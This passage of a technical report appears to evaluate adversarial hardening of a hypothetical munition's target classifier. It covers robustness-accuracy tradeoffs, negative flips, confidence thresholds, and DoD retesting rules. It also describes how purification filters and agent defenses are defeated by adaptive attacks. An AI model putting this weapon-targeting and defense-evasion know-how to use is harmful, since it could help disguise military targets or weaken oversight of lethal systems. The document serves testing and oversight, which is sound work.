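5. Report clean and robust accuracy for both models, with intervals that cover the variation between seeds and the limited number of test images.

Setting the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance stops developers from choosing whichever snapshot of the model looks best afterwards. Kira and colleagues set a limit of five points. Plain adversarial training produced no usable snapshot within that limit for either of the two models they hardened. Their method also penalises the model when its output for an attacked image drifts from the original model's output for the clean one. Within the limit, it raised the share of attacked images matched to the right place from zero to 47.3% for one model and 55.3% for the other.

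However, the five-point limit applied only to the validation images used to choose snapshots. On test collections with very different conditions, the loss in accuracy on clean images reached 24 points. If the munition's developers measured the loss on summer images, they would know little about the loss in snow.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, provide a good example of why both the seeds and the baseline matter. They trained classifiers to recognise three hand gestures that control a robot, using five seeds for each. Their largest hardened model, a vision transformer with 304 million weights, classified 88.9% of new test images correctly. Its unhardened twin managed 85.9%, so hardening seems to have helped by three points. But the standard deviations between seeds were 3.1 and 2.5 points, which gives a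 95% interval for the difference of

$$3.0 \pm 2.31\sqrt{\frac{3.1^2+2.5^2}{5}} \;=\; 3.0 \pm 4.1$$

The true effect could therefore range from a loss of one point to a gain of seven. (2.31 is the standard multiplier for two groups of five runs.) A much smaller transformer with ordinary training scored 94.1%, which is 5.2 points better than the hardened model, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.1. A programme that would otherwise have deployed the small model should count the 5.2 points as its loss, even though the large hardened model was not measurably less accurate than its unhardened counterpart.

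With 459 test images, an accuracy near 89% is also uncertain by about three points either way, even for a single trained model.

### Retraining the model

Some hardening methods retrain the classifier, and others leave its weights unchanged and add a component around it. The table gives results for the main methods, including two that add a component. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a mixture of classifiers in *MixedNUTS*, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) retested an input filter with a stronger attack in *ADBM*. The papers use different networks and attacks, so results are best compared within each row.

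| Method | Data | Clean | Robust | Comparison (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training (Waseda and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 50.0% | Ordinary training: 94.2% / 0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, all weights (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 41.2% | Unhardened model: 96.3% / 0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, 3.6% of weights (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 41.6% | Unhardened model: 96.3% / 0% |
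| Adversarial training with 500,000 extra images (Raghunathan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 58.5% | Without the extra images: 87.3% / 45.8% |
| Large model with an advanced training scheme (Lechner and colleagues) | Robot gestures | 88.9% | 89.7% | Unhardened twin: 85.9% / 20.8% |
| Mixture of two classifiers (Bai and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | about 83% | about 42% | Robust classifier alone: about 75% / 43% |
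| Input purification (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 45.8% | Original, weaker test: 90.1% / 71.3% |

Full adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the network in the first row by 11.7 points. Training against an even stronger attack may add very little robustness. Wang and Liu compared two versions of a training method called ReBAT, one of which raised the attack limit to 10/255 partway through training. That version had slightly higher robust accuracy (50.9% versus 50.7%) but lower clean accuracy (77.6% versus 82.1%).

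Adversarial fine-tuning starts from an existing model, as the developers did with B. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that changing only a few weights would not preserve A's behaviour. LoRA, a popular technique, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here equal to 5.5% of the model's size. It lowered clean accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 85.0% when they fine-tuned every weight. Updating only the 3.6% of weights that respond most to attacks gave 82.6%. An evaluator therefore shouldn't accept a small percentage of changed weights as evidence that the model behaves much as before.

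The losses were larger on harder tasks. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced clean accuracy from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 80.9% to 58.8% on a 200-class collection. The hardened model was also less accurate on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, scoring 69.6% compared with 77.0% for the unhardened model. If the same holds for the munition, B could be more resistant to attack than A but less accurate in fog.

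Extra data looks like the most reliable way to improve both kinds of accuracy, as the results of Raghunathan and colleagues suggest. Developers can also generate synthetic images, but Li and colleagues warn that adversarial training with generated images does not generalise well to kinds of attack absent from training.

Larger models can help, but not always. Lechner and colleagues hardened a conventional network with 58 million weights at their highest attack limit, 8/255. It classified 41.7% of test images correctly, and 44.5% of validation images correctly under attack. A program that always answered "idle", the most common gesture, would score about 41% and 45%, so the network had probably stopped telling the gestures apart. Someone who saw only the robust accuracy might have thought the hardening had partly worked. Bai and colleagues also enlarged a network trained with TRADES and found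 no improvement in either kind of accuracy, probably because the training schedule did not suit the larger network. A munition's onboard computer also limits model size.

### Mixtures, filters and detectors

A mixture runs an accurate standard classifier and a robust one side by side and averages their outputs. In MixedNUTS, the standard classifier puts its whole vote, with weight $1-\alpha$, on one class. The robust classifier divides its vote, with weight $\alpha$, according to how probable it rates each class. When the two disagree, the robust classifier prevails if

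$$h_{\text{robust choice}} - h_{\text{standard choice}} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where each $h$ is the probability that the robust classifier gives to that class. With $\alpha$ = 0.8, it needs a margin of 0.25. The method works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS widens that difference with a three-parameter formula and needs no further training of either network. On CIFAR-100, it gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy over the robust classifier alone and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested it with attacks that they had strengthened specifically against mixtures, which makes the result more credible.

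Adaptive smoothing, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), adds a third network, adapted from an attack detector, that adjusts the balance between the two classifiers for each image. With the same two classifiers as MixedNUTS, it gained 10.0 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy. Among the hardened models in VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, a mixture came closest to the best unhardened model, trailing it by 4.3 points.

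The munition's developers could mix version A with a robust classifier without changing A's weights. The result would still be a new version, because the robust classifier would change the classification of some natural images, including some that A classified correctly.

Input purification tries to remove the attack before the classifier receives the image. The well-known DiffPure method adds random noise to drown out the crafted change, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 71.3% on CIFAR-10. Purification takes dozens of steps, so an attacker needs a lot of memory to compute the full gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the answer. The random noise also makes a single gradient calculation unreliable. Li and colleagues used a memory-saving technique to compute the full gradient and averaged it over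 20 draws of the noise at each of 200 attack steps. Robust accuracy fell to 45.8%. They tested only 512 images, but the resulting error of about four points is too small to explain the drop of about 25.

*TARO* (2026) reports 0% robust accuracy for two standard diffusion filters against an attack that uses smooth, large-scale patterns instead of pixel-level noise. The threat model is different, so this result doesn't replace the 45.8% figure. But smooth patterns may be closer to what an opponent could paint on a vehicle, and filters designed to remove noise tend to leave them in place.

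Simpler filters also fail once the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two of them, JPEG compression and added noise, as protection for AI agents that view web-shop pages. They lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 and 3.4 points. Robust accuracy was about 40% with either filter when the attacker didn't know which one the agent used, but it fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise when the attacker knew. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% intervals are wide, but even their upper ends (16.7% and 20.0%) are well below 40%. An evaluator who assumes a white-box attacker should not count robustness that depends on keeping the filter secret.

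When a detector withholds the classifier's output because it suspects an attack, testers need to count unanswered images as well as right and wrong answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of natural images, and a detector wrongly withholds 3% of its answers at random. The system gives a right answer on 92.2% of images, a wrong answer on 4.9%, and no answer on 3%. Reporting accuracy only for the answered images would give 95% and leave out the withheld ones. For the munition, withholding a nomination protects an ambulance but also lets real targets go. Testers should attack the detector and the classifier together, and check whether an opponent can trigger the detector on purpose to protect a tank. A detector leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, which may preserve some of the evidence from A's acceptance trials.

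### Radar, surveillance video and robots

*SAIPAS* (2025) reports baseline accuracies of 98.8% to 99.7% for five unhardened classifiers on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Because these accuracies are so high, a small loss from hardening would greatly increase the error rate. A loss of 3.5 percentage points, the smallest average loss in VanillaBench, would multiply it by between 4 and 13. The baseline accuracies may be too high, since the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

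*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adversarially trained radar classifiers on MSTAR and a collection of ship images, then compressed the classifiers by up to 18.3 times to fit on small processors such as those in satellites. The procedure keeps the loss of robust accuracy within a set tolerance, but a tester would also need to check clean accuracy. The paper limits adversarial changes to 8/255, partly because people can't see changes that small. That reason matters less for radar, where an opponent has to alter or interfere with the signal that the target reflects.

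For vision-language models, which relate images to text, the evidence is mixed. Kira and colleagues note that adversarial fine-tuning of large pretrained image encoders, including the one in the vision-language model CLIP, preserves clean accuracy better than older defences for image search, which lost about 15 to 26 points. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) hardened a surveillance system that compares stretches of video with the words "normal" and "abnormal". They report large gains under attack and describe its performance on ordinary video as competitive, but a system that is competitive with other methods may still perform worse than its own unhardened version.

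These figures can help developers choose which methods to try, but none of them comes from a fielded weapon or from the kind of airborne visible-light or infrared camera that a loitering munition would carry.

Experiments on robots are more relevant to weapons in one respect, because they measure how a whole system behaves and not just how accurate its classifier is. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot that follows a person and obeys hand gestures. Hardening its gesture classifier at a limit of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 92.8%, and a limit of 2/255 lowered it to 71.9%. Over seven test scenarios, the unhardened robot and the first hardened one each misread two gestures, while the second hardened one misread 18. The 5.6-point loss in accuracy had no visible effect on the robot's behaviour, but the larger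 loss made it unreliable.

The conflict was clearer in the robot's steering network. With ordinary training, the network completed all seven scenarios, but a crafted laser scan could make it drive forward with an object 10 cm in front of it. The researchers then trained networks with a mathematical guarantee against this, at three levels of strictness. These networks completed five, four and none of the scenarios. The first two failed only while driving forward, close to the conditions the guarantee covered. The researchers concluded that adversarial training left the robot worse off overall.

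Their 2022 study re-examined this conclusion with 456 models and newer techniques, including larger networks and vision transformers. The techniques helped, but the researchers still judged the loss of ordinary accuracy to be about ten times greater than the improvements. In a driving simulator, most models with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road, but no model hardened at the higher limits could drive safely. In autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data, hardening made every type of model worse.

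Both studies measured the robots' behaviour in scenarios without attacks, so the verdict of a net loss assumes that attacks are rare. The network of Waseda and colleagues shows how rare they would have to be. Hardening lost it 11.7 points on natural images and gained it 50.0 points on attacked ones. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacked, the hardened network is right more often when

$$50.0\,q > 11.7\,(1-q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > 0.19$$

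If fewer than 19% of inputs were under attack, the ordinary network would make fewer mistakes than the hardened one. This threshold is only a rough guide for a weapon, because the opponent chooses what share of inputs to attack and some errors are far worse than others.

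## Finding changes in behaviour that the average hides

Average accuracy measures how many errors a version makes, but not which inputs it gets wrong. Two versions with the same accuracy can fail on different images, and evaluators in a weapon programme need to know whether the new failures are lorries mistaken for buses or ambulances mistaken for targets. They can find out by running both versions on the same images and comparing the answers one by one.

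### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is an input that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. Inputs on which both versions are right, or both wrong, leave the number of errors unchanged, so

$$\text{new error} = \text{old error} + \text{negative flips} - \text{positive flips}$$

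where every term is a share of the same set of inputs. Comparing averages therefore reveals only the difference between the two kinds of flip. If the error rate stays the same, there may have been no flips at all, or thousands that cancelled out.

Flips are common even when developers change nothing on purpose. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Because their accuracy was equal, replacing either copy with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips. Replacing a much weaker network, AlexNet, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still produced about 3% negative flips.

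Two such networks make many of the same errors. When Yan and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 twice, the error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, and the negative flip rate was 6.44%. If the errors had been independent, the expected negative flip rate would have been 69.76% × 30.29%, or 21.1%.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same effect in text classifiers. They trained copies of the language model BERT from the same pretrained weights, changing only the random seed. Accuracy moved by less than a percentage point on each of four tasks, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of the answers were negative flips. Version B started from A's weights, which probably reduces flips but doesn't prevent them.

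Suppose evaluators run A and B on 20,000 labelled natural images, of which 1,000 show ambulances. A misclassifies 400 images. B has 220 negative flips and 180 positive flips, so it misclassifies 440, and the error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%.

| Images | Number | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in errors | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 1,000 | 120 | 10 | +110 | +11.0 points |
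| All other vehicles | 19,000 | 100 | 170 | −70 | −0.4 points |
| Total | 20,000 | 220 | 180 | +40 | +0.2 points |

B is slightly better than A on most vehicles but much worse on the ones that the acceptance claim is about. A developer who saw only the total would think that hardening had barely reduced performance.

### Uneven losses across classes

Real hardened models show the same kind of unevenness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without attacks and compared its errors on natural images by class. The error rate for cats rose from 11.3% to 34.8%, and for dogs from 10.0% to 26.9%. For cars it rose only from 1.8% to 6.1%, and for ships from 3.5% to 6.4%. The classes that lost most were those where the ordinary network already made the most errors. Cats also gained little robustness, since attacks still succeeded on 82.7%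 of cat images, compared with 34.3% of car images.

The cat class lost far more percentage points of accuracy than the car class, but the error rate roughly tripled for both. A natural-reliability claim limits the error rate, so an easy class could exceed its limit after a loss of accuracy that looks small compared with the losses in other classes.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with an artificial task in which one class is more spread out than the other. In a version with a single measurement, the compact class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The dividing line that minimises the average error is at −0.34, which gives an error rate of 4.8% for the compact class and 12.1% for the spread-out one.

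If an attacker can shift any measurement by 0.5, the worst attack moves both classes towards each other. The best line is then the one for centres at −1.5 and +1.5, which is at −0.08. On natural inputs, this line lowers the compact class's error rate to 2.8% and raises the spread-out class's to 14.9%. The average rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, because hardening has mostly moved errors from the compact class to the spread-out one.

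Later work has confirmed that hardening affects classes unequally, though much of it concerns robust accuracy. *GF-Score* (2026) cites differences of more than 30 points in robust accuracy between classes and says researchers are still working on the problem. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews several remedies, most of which give each class its own weight or attack limit during training. These might help the munition's developers if ambulances are a hard class, but a weaker attack limit for ambulances could also leave that class more vulnerable to adversarial attack.

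### Weather, blur and backgrounds

Hardening can improve a model's performance on some degraded images and harm it on others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. They averaged the results for each corruption over five levels of severity.

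| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 87% | −9 |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | +23 |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | +15 |
| Pixelation | 73% | 85% | +12 |
| Snow | 85% | 83% | −2 |
| Low contrast | 82% | 77% | −5 |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | −17 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 81% | +4 |

Hardening made the network worse in fog, but an evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it made the network better in bad conditions. The effect also depends on how severe the conditions are. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

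The researchers explain the differences by the scale of the patterns that each corruption disturbs. Noise changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, while fog and low contrast alter broad, gradual patterns of light and dark. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns, so it makes fewer errors on noisy images and more on foggy ones. The researchers checked this by adding artificial patterns of different scales to the images. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the hardened one when they added only the broadest patterns, but many more errors than the hardened one when they added fine patterns.

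This explanation doesn't lead to an easy fix. Training on random noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog lowered accuracy in fog itself, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest severity. Training with AutoAugment, a more varied set of image transformations, raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, but that network had no adversarial training. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, combined AutoAugment with adversarial training. The average accuracy of TRADES on corrupted images rose from 75.9% to 79.6%, but plain adversarial training stayed at about 76%.

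Greater reliance on backgrounds is another change that the average may hide. A classifier may learn that vehicles on town streets are civilian and vehicles beside a treeline are military. It would then do well in ordinary tests but fail when an ambulance parks beside the trees. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that hardening can increase this reliance. If the combined size of an attacker's changes is limited, a model that uses both the vehicle and the background forces the attacker to divide those changes between them. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount, so the background helps the model only if its cues are too strong for the allowed change to reverse.

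Their tests on 20 hardened networks fit this argument. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class or from images of random classes, and measured the difference in accuracy. The difference was larger than for the ordinary networks in nine of the ten models hardened under a combined limit, but in only five of the ten hardened under a per-pixel limit. In a second test, with birds on land and water backgrounds, the counts were ten and six. The developers hardened B under a per-pixel limit, so greater reliance on backgrounds is possible and worth checking for, but not expected.

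The hardened networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. Those photographs have unusual viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds, any of which might be responsible. A munition has to recognise vehicles from many angles, so the result is relevant whichever was the cause.

### Confidence scores and the engagement threshold

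Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. A weapon system might nominate a target only if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise hand the decision to an operator. Hardening tends to lower these scores. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 hardened models with ordinary models of the same architectures. The hardened models generally gave lower confidence scores, even on clean images, whether their answers were right or wrong.

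Lower confidence can be an improvement, since ordinary networks are often very confident when they are wrong. But Grabinski and colleagues found that hardened models were not always better calibrated on clean images. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence score is 0.9. On clean CIFAR images, the scores of hardened and ordinary models separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On clean ImageNet photographs, the ordinary model's scores did this best, although the researchers had only a few ImageNet models to compare.

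A threshold set for A may therefore have a different effect in B. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and both versions recognise a tank, A with a score of 0.95 and B with 0.85. A nominates the tank and B hands it to the operator, but a count of changed labels would miss this difference because both versions give the same label. If this happens often, operators will get many more requests than they did in the acceptance trials. Developers might lower the threshold to 0.80 to compensate, but that would create another new version, in which B would also nominate an ambulance that it mistakes for a tank with a score of 0.83.

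The effect on scores also depends on the hardening method. Sournac and colleagues trained several kinds of hardened model under the same conditions and measured the share of images classified wrongly but with enough confidence to be accepted, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. On clean CIFAR-10 images, plain adversarial training and TRADES had similar accuracy (85.1% and 84.5%), but their average shares of accepted errors were 2.8% and 3.8%. Two candidates for version B could therefore have almost the same clean accuracy, yet about a third more errors could get past the threshold with one than with the other.

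Thresholds protected the models poorly under attack. With the threshold set so that 5% of accepted answers were wrong, three of the stronger existing methods could accept answers for only 18% to 26% of attacked images. The researchers' own method, which trains the confidence scores along with the answers, did better, so developers may be able to avoid part of this problem.

### Finding flips without labelling every image

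Labelling images is expensive, but evaluators don't need to label all 20,000 to find the flips. If A and B give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so every flip is an image on which they disagree. Evaluators can calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of such images, without knowing any correct answers. In the example, A and B disagree on the 400 flips and on any of the 220 images they both got wrong in different ways, so they disagree on between 400 and 620 images, or 2.0% to 3.1%. Labelling those would reveal every flip and the exact change in the number of errors, but not the total error rate, because any images that both got wrong with the same answer would remain unlabelled.

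This method works on the ground, where evaluators can run both versions. A munition in flight would probably run only B, so a signal that a particular answer was likely to be a negative flip would be useful. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026). They studied six updates, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The candidate signals included each model's confidence and several measures of how far the update had changed the model's probabilities or internal representations.

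No signal was best for every task or every update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, the closest of these tasks to image classification. On one such benchmark, among questions the old model had answered correctly, confidence was lower on a random negative flip than on a random correct answer 82% to 85% of the time (chance is 50%). But when a system is in use, its operators don't know which questions the old model would have answered correctly. Over all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model's confidence is also low on many questions that both models get wrong.

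For programming and harder mathematics, signals that compared the two models added useful information more often. The old model's confidence predicted negative flips poorly there, so these flips are not simply the questions it found hard. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they discuss, the better of two candidate signals caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips, but only one case gave a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points. That case was a programming benchmark with fewer than 20 negative flips per update, so the gain may not replicate.

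These were ordinary updates to language models, not adversarial hardening, but the evidence from images is similar. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips had relatively high uncertainty, but no cut-off separated them cleanly from other images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that when a model's classes lie close to the decision boundary, a slight shift in it can flip even answers the old model gave confidently. Evaluators who checked only B's low-confidence answers would therefore miss some flips, including those most likely to pass the engagement threshold.

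### Comparing A and B step by step

For the munition, the comparison could run as follows:

1. Freeze both versions, including their thresholds and image processing. Collect recorded sensor data that neither version saw in training.
2. Replay the same data through both complete systems. Record each answer, its confidence score, and the resulting action: nominate, ignore or hand over.
3. List every input on which the answers or the actions differ. Ask people to label these inputs without telling them which version gave which answer.
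4. Count negative and positive flips separately by vehicle class, range, weather, sensor and consequence, using groups chosen before anyone sees the results.
5. For several thresholds, count B's correct nominations, wrong nominations and handovers, and compare them with A's at its accepted threshold.
6. Repeat the comparison between A and an unhardened twin of B.

Evaluators should also count errors by consequence, because errors in the same class can differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose that in 115 of the 120 negative flips among ambulances, B mistakes the ambulance for a delivery van, which is also a protected vehicle. In the other five, B mistakes it for a military truck and nominates it. The 170 positive flips among other vehicles would not make up for these five wrong nominations. Five in 1,000 images would be a serious warning about a version that is supposed to make fewer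 than one per 1,000 encounters, even though an encounter may involve many images.

Dividing the images into many small groups creates false alarms. Five classes, four ranges, five kinds of weather and two sensors make 200 combinations, averaging 100 images each. If the 220 negative flips fell at random, a typical group would have one, but about five groups would have four or more. A bad result in a small group is therefore a reason to collect fresh images of that kind and test again. The ambulance result, with 120 negative flips against 10 positive ones, is far too lopsided to be chance.

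Step 6 separates the effect of hardening from the effect of retraining. Suppose the twin has 90 negative and 95 positive flips relative to A, including 6 negative and 5 positive flips among the ambulances. Retraining alone then causes many flips but hardly changes the error rate, and hardening accounts for roughly 114 of B's 120 negative flips among ambulances. The comparison can't show which particular images flipped because of hardening, since a twin trained with another random seed would flip different ones.

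Misclassifying an ambulance is equally dangerous whatever caused the flip, so all of B's errors count, even those the twin also makes. But if the twin had produced most of the ambulance flips, the developers should look for a fix in the extra training rather than the hardening method.

### Training a new version to keep the old one's correct answers

Developers can also train directly against negative flips, which Yan and colleagues call positive-congruent training. The simplest approach, giving more weight to training images that the old model got right, reduced negative flips in ResNet-18 only from 6.44% to 5.72%. Their better method, focal distillation, penalises the new model when its raw scores differ from the old model's, with six times the penalty on images that the old model got right. This cut negative flips to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

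Using the average output of 16 networks for both the old version and the new one reduced negative flips to 1.70% and also lowered the error rate. But this takes 16 times the computation, and a programme would have had to plan for it before accepting A.

Averaging the weights of the two versions needs no extra computation in flight. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) started a new text classifier from the old one's weights, trained it on additional data, and then took a weighted average of the old and new weights. This reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the new model's higher accuracy.

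None of these experiments involved attacks, and hardening adds a difficulty because the old model, A, is the one the red team could fool. Pulling B towards A's answers or weights might bring back some of the weaknesses the developers were trying to remove. They could pull B lightly, perhaps only on natural images of protected vehicles, but they would then have to repeat the attacks on the new version as well as replay the natural images.

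## When the rules require a changed weapon model to be tested again

Comparing A and B image by image is good practice, but a programme short of time may do only what the rules require. The main US rules are Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101, which governs the operational testing of systems that contain AI. Both call for testing after a change, but neither specifies how much. The directive is due for an update.

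### Which text of the directive applies

The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review.

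The deadline was September 3. Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in late July, and there was no public sign of a new text by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or signed a revision without publishing it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) is therefore the latest public version and probably the one in force. An evaluator should still check with the department before relying on a particular clause.

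Public accounts of NSPM-11 give few clues about what an update would do to the testing rules. The summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the aim of making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is a reason to keep the rules. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quotes another aim, removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Someone could easily describe a retest as such a barrier, since it delays every new version.

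### Testing after a change

The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so the invented munition falls under it whether or not an operator approves each attack. It requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. Under its definition, failures can result from decoys, spoofing and other enemy action, as well as from coding errors and unexpected situations. A wrong nomination can be a failure whether or not an opponent caused it, so the programme needs evidence for both the natural-reliability claim and the adversarial claim.

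The same definition requires the programme to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A hardened version B that looked safe only because it almost never nominated anything would not satisfy it.

The directive's main retesting clause applies after initial operational testing, the realistic trials a weapon goes through before full production. From then on, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The clause does not exempt small changes, so retraining the weights, adding a filter and moving a threshold all count. But the directive does not specify how much testing is "appropriate" or define a critical safety feature.

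An evaluator would probably count the ability to recognise an ambulance as a critical safety feature. A developer might argue that the phrase covers only the abort command and the limits on where the munition may fly, which adversarial training doesn't affect. On the developer's reading, B could pass the check despite 120 negative flips among 1,000 images of ambulances. The evaluator's reading better fits the purpose of the rules, which is to minimise unintended engagements. The two sides should agree on the meaning before anyone sees B's results.

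Another clause calls for tailored tests of each "new or revised operating state", as the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation directs. An operating state is a variable that reflects the system's status, such as whether it is searching, tracking or waiting for an operator. If a change alters how the system can move between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

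These terms suit conventional software, where a change often adds or alters a mode, but they fit neural networks badly. B has the same modes as A but enters them in response to different images. For example, a lower confidence score can make it refer a tank to the operator instead of nominating it. It isn't clear that this counts as a revised state. An attack detector that made the munition withhold suspicious answers would plainly add a state, even though it changed none of the classifier's weights. The clause therefore applies more clearly to the detector than to retraining, which could change the classifier's answers much more.

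The directive also requires testers to use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. Replaying recorded images through both versions would fit that requirement. The military service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or environment that call for more tests, so that the weapon continues to "avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties". This duty applies even if the developers don't change the model. If opponents start painting deceptive patterns on their vehicles, A may need more adversarial testing while the developers are still training B.

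### When senior officials must approve the weapon again

Some changes also require new approval from senior officials, depending first on whether the weapon is autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, is exempt from this approval if it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously.

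If an operator must select each vehicle that the munition attacks, neither A nor B needs this review. If the munition can attack a nominated vehicle without that selection, it probably does need the review. Launching it with an instruction to find tanks does not count as selecting a target, because a general class of vehicle is not a specific group of targets.

The exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, which can differ from what the weapon can do. Tan points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they could act fully autonomously. Developers could substantially change the classifier in such a weapon without the three officials reviewing the change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition,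 hardening a targeting model on a ground station might also count as modifying a weapon.

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside the scope of what officials approved. Hardening raises the question of whether the algorithms and the expected countermeasures have changed that much.

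The developers could say that B uses the same algorithm as A with different weights, since the network's architecture hasn't changed. The glossary of Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. That partly supports the developers, because it separates the algorithm from the resulting weights. But they also added an attack loop to the training, which changed the process that produces the weights.

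The change in behaviour seems a better guide than either argument, since Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small share of the weights can greatly reduce clean accuracy. An official who judged the size of a change by the amount of new code or the share of weights changed could badly underestimate it.

The original approval determines whether the expected countermeasures differ. If the officials approved A on the assumption that opponents would use camouflage nets and dummy vehicles, small crafted patterns are probably outside its scope, but they may be within it if the approval covered attempts to deceive the classifier in general. A programme can avoid much of this argument by writing the threat model into the original approval.

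The clause applies to modified versions of a weapon, so a programme that discovers a new attack and repairs the classifier may need a new senior review, while one that discovers the attack and leaves the classifier unrepaired would not need one under this clause. This gives programmes a small incentive to delay the repair, although they would still have a duty to monitor the weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the approval requirements and does not mention testing, so B would still need its tests. The services must also arrange a legal review when they modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Hardening seems to count as a modification, and lawyers who judged A partly on its errors with protected vehicles would want to know how B's errors differ.

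### What the testing manual adds

The manual requires tests on both ordinary and crafted inputs. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as they did for A and B. It does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or "other advanced types of AI", but the department plans to extend it to them when their testing procedures mature.

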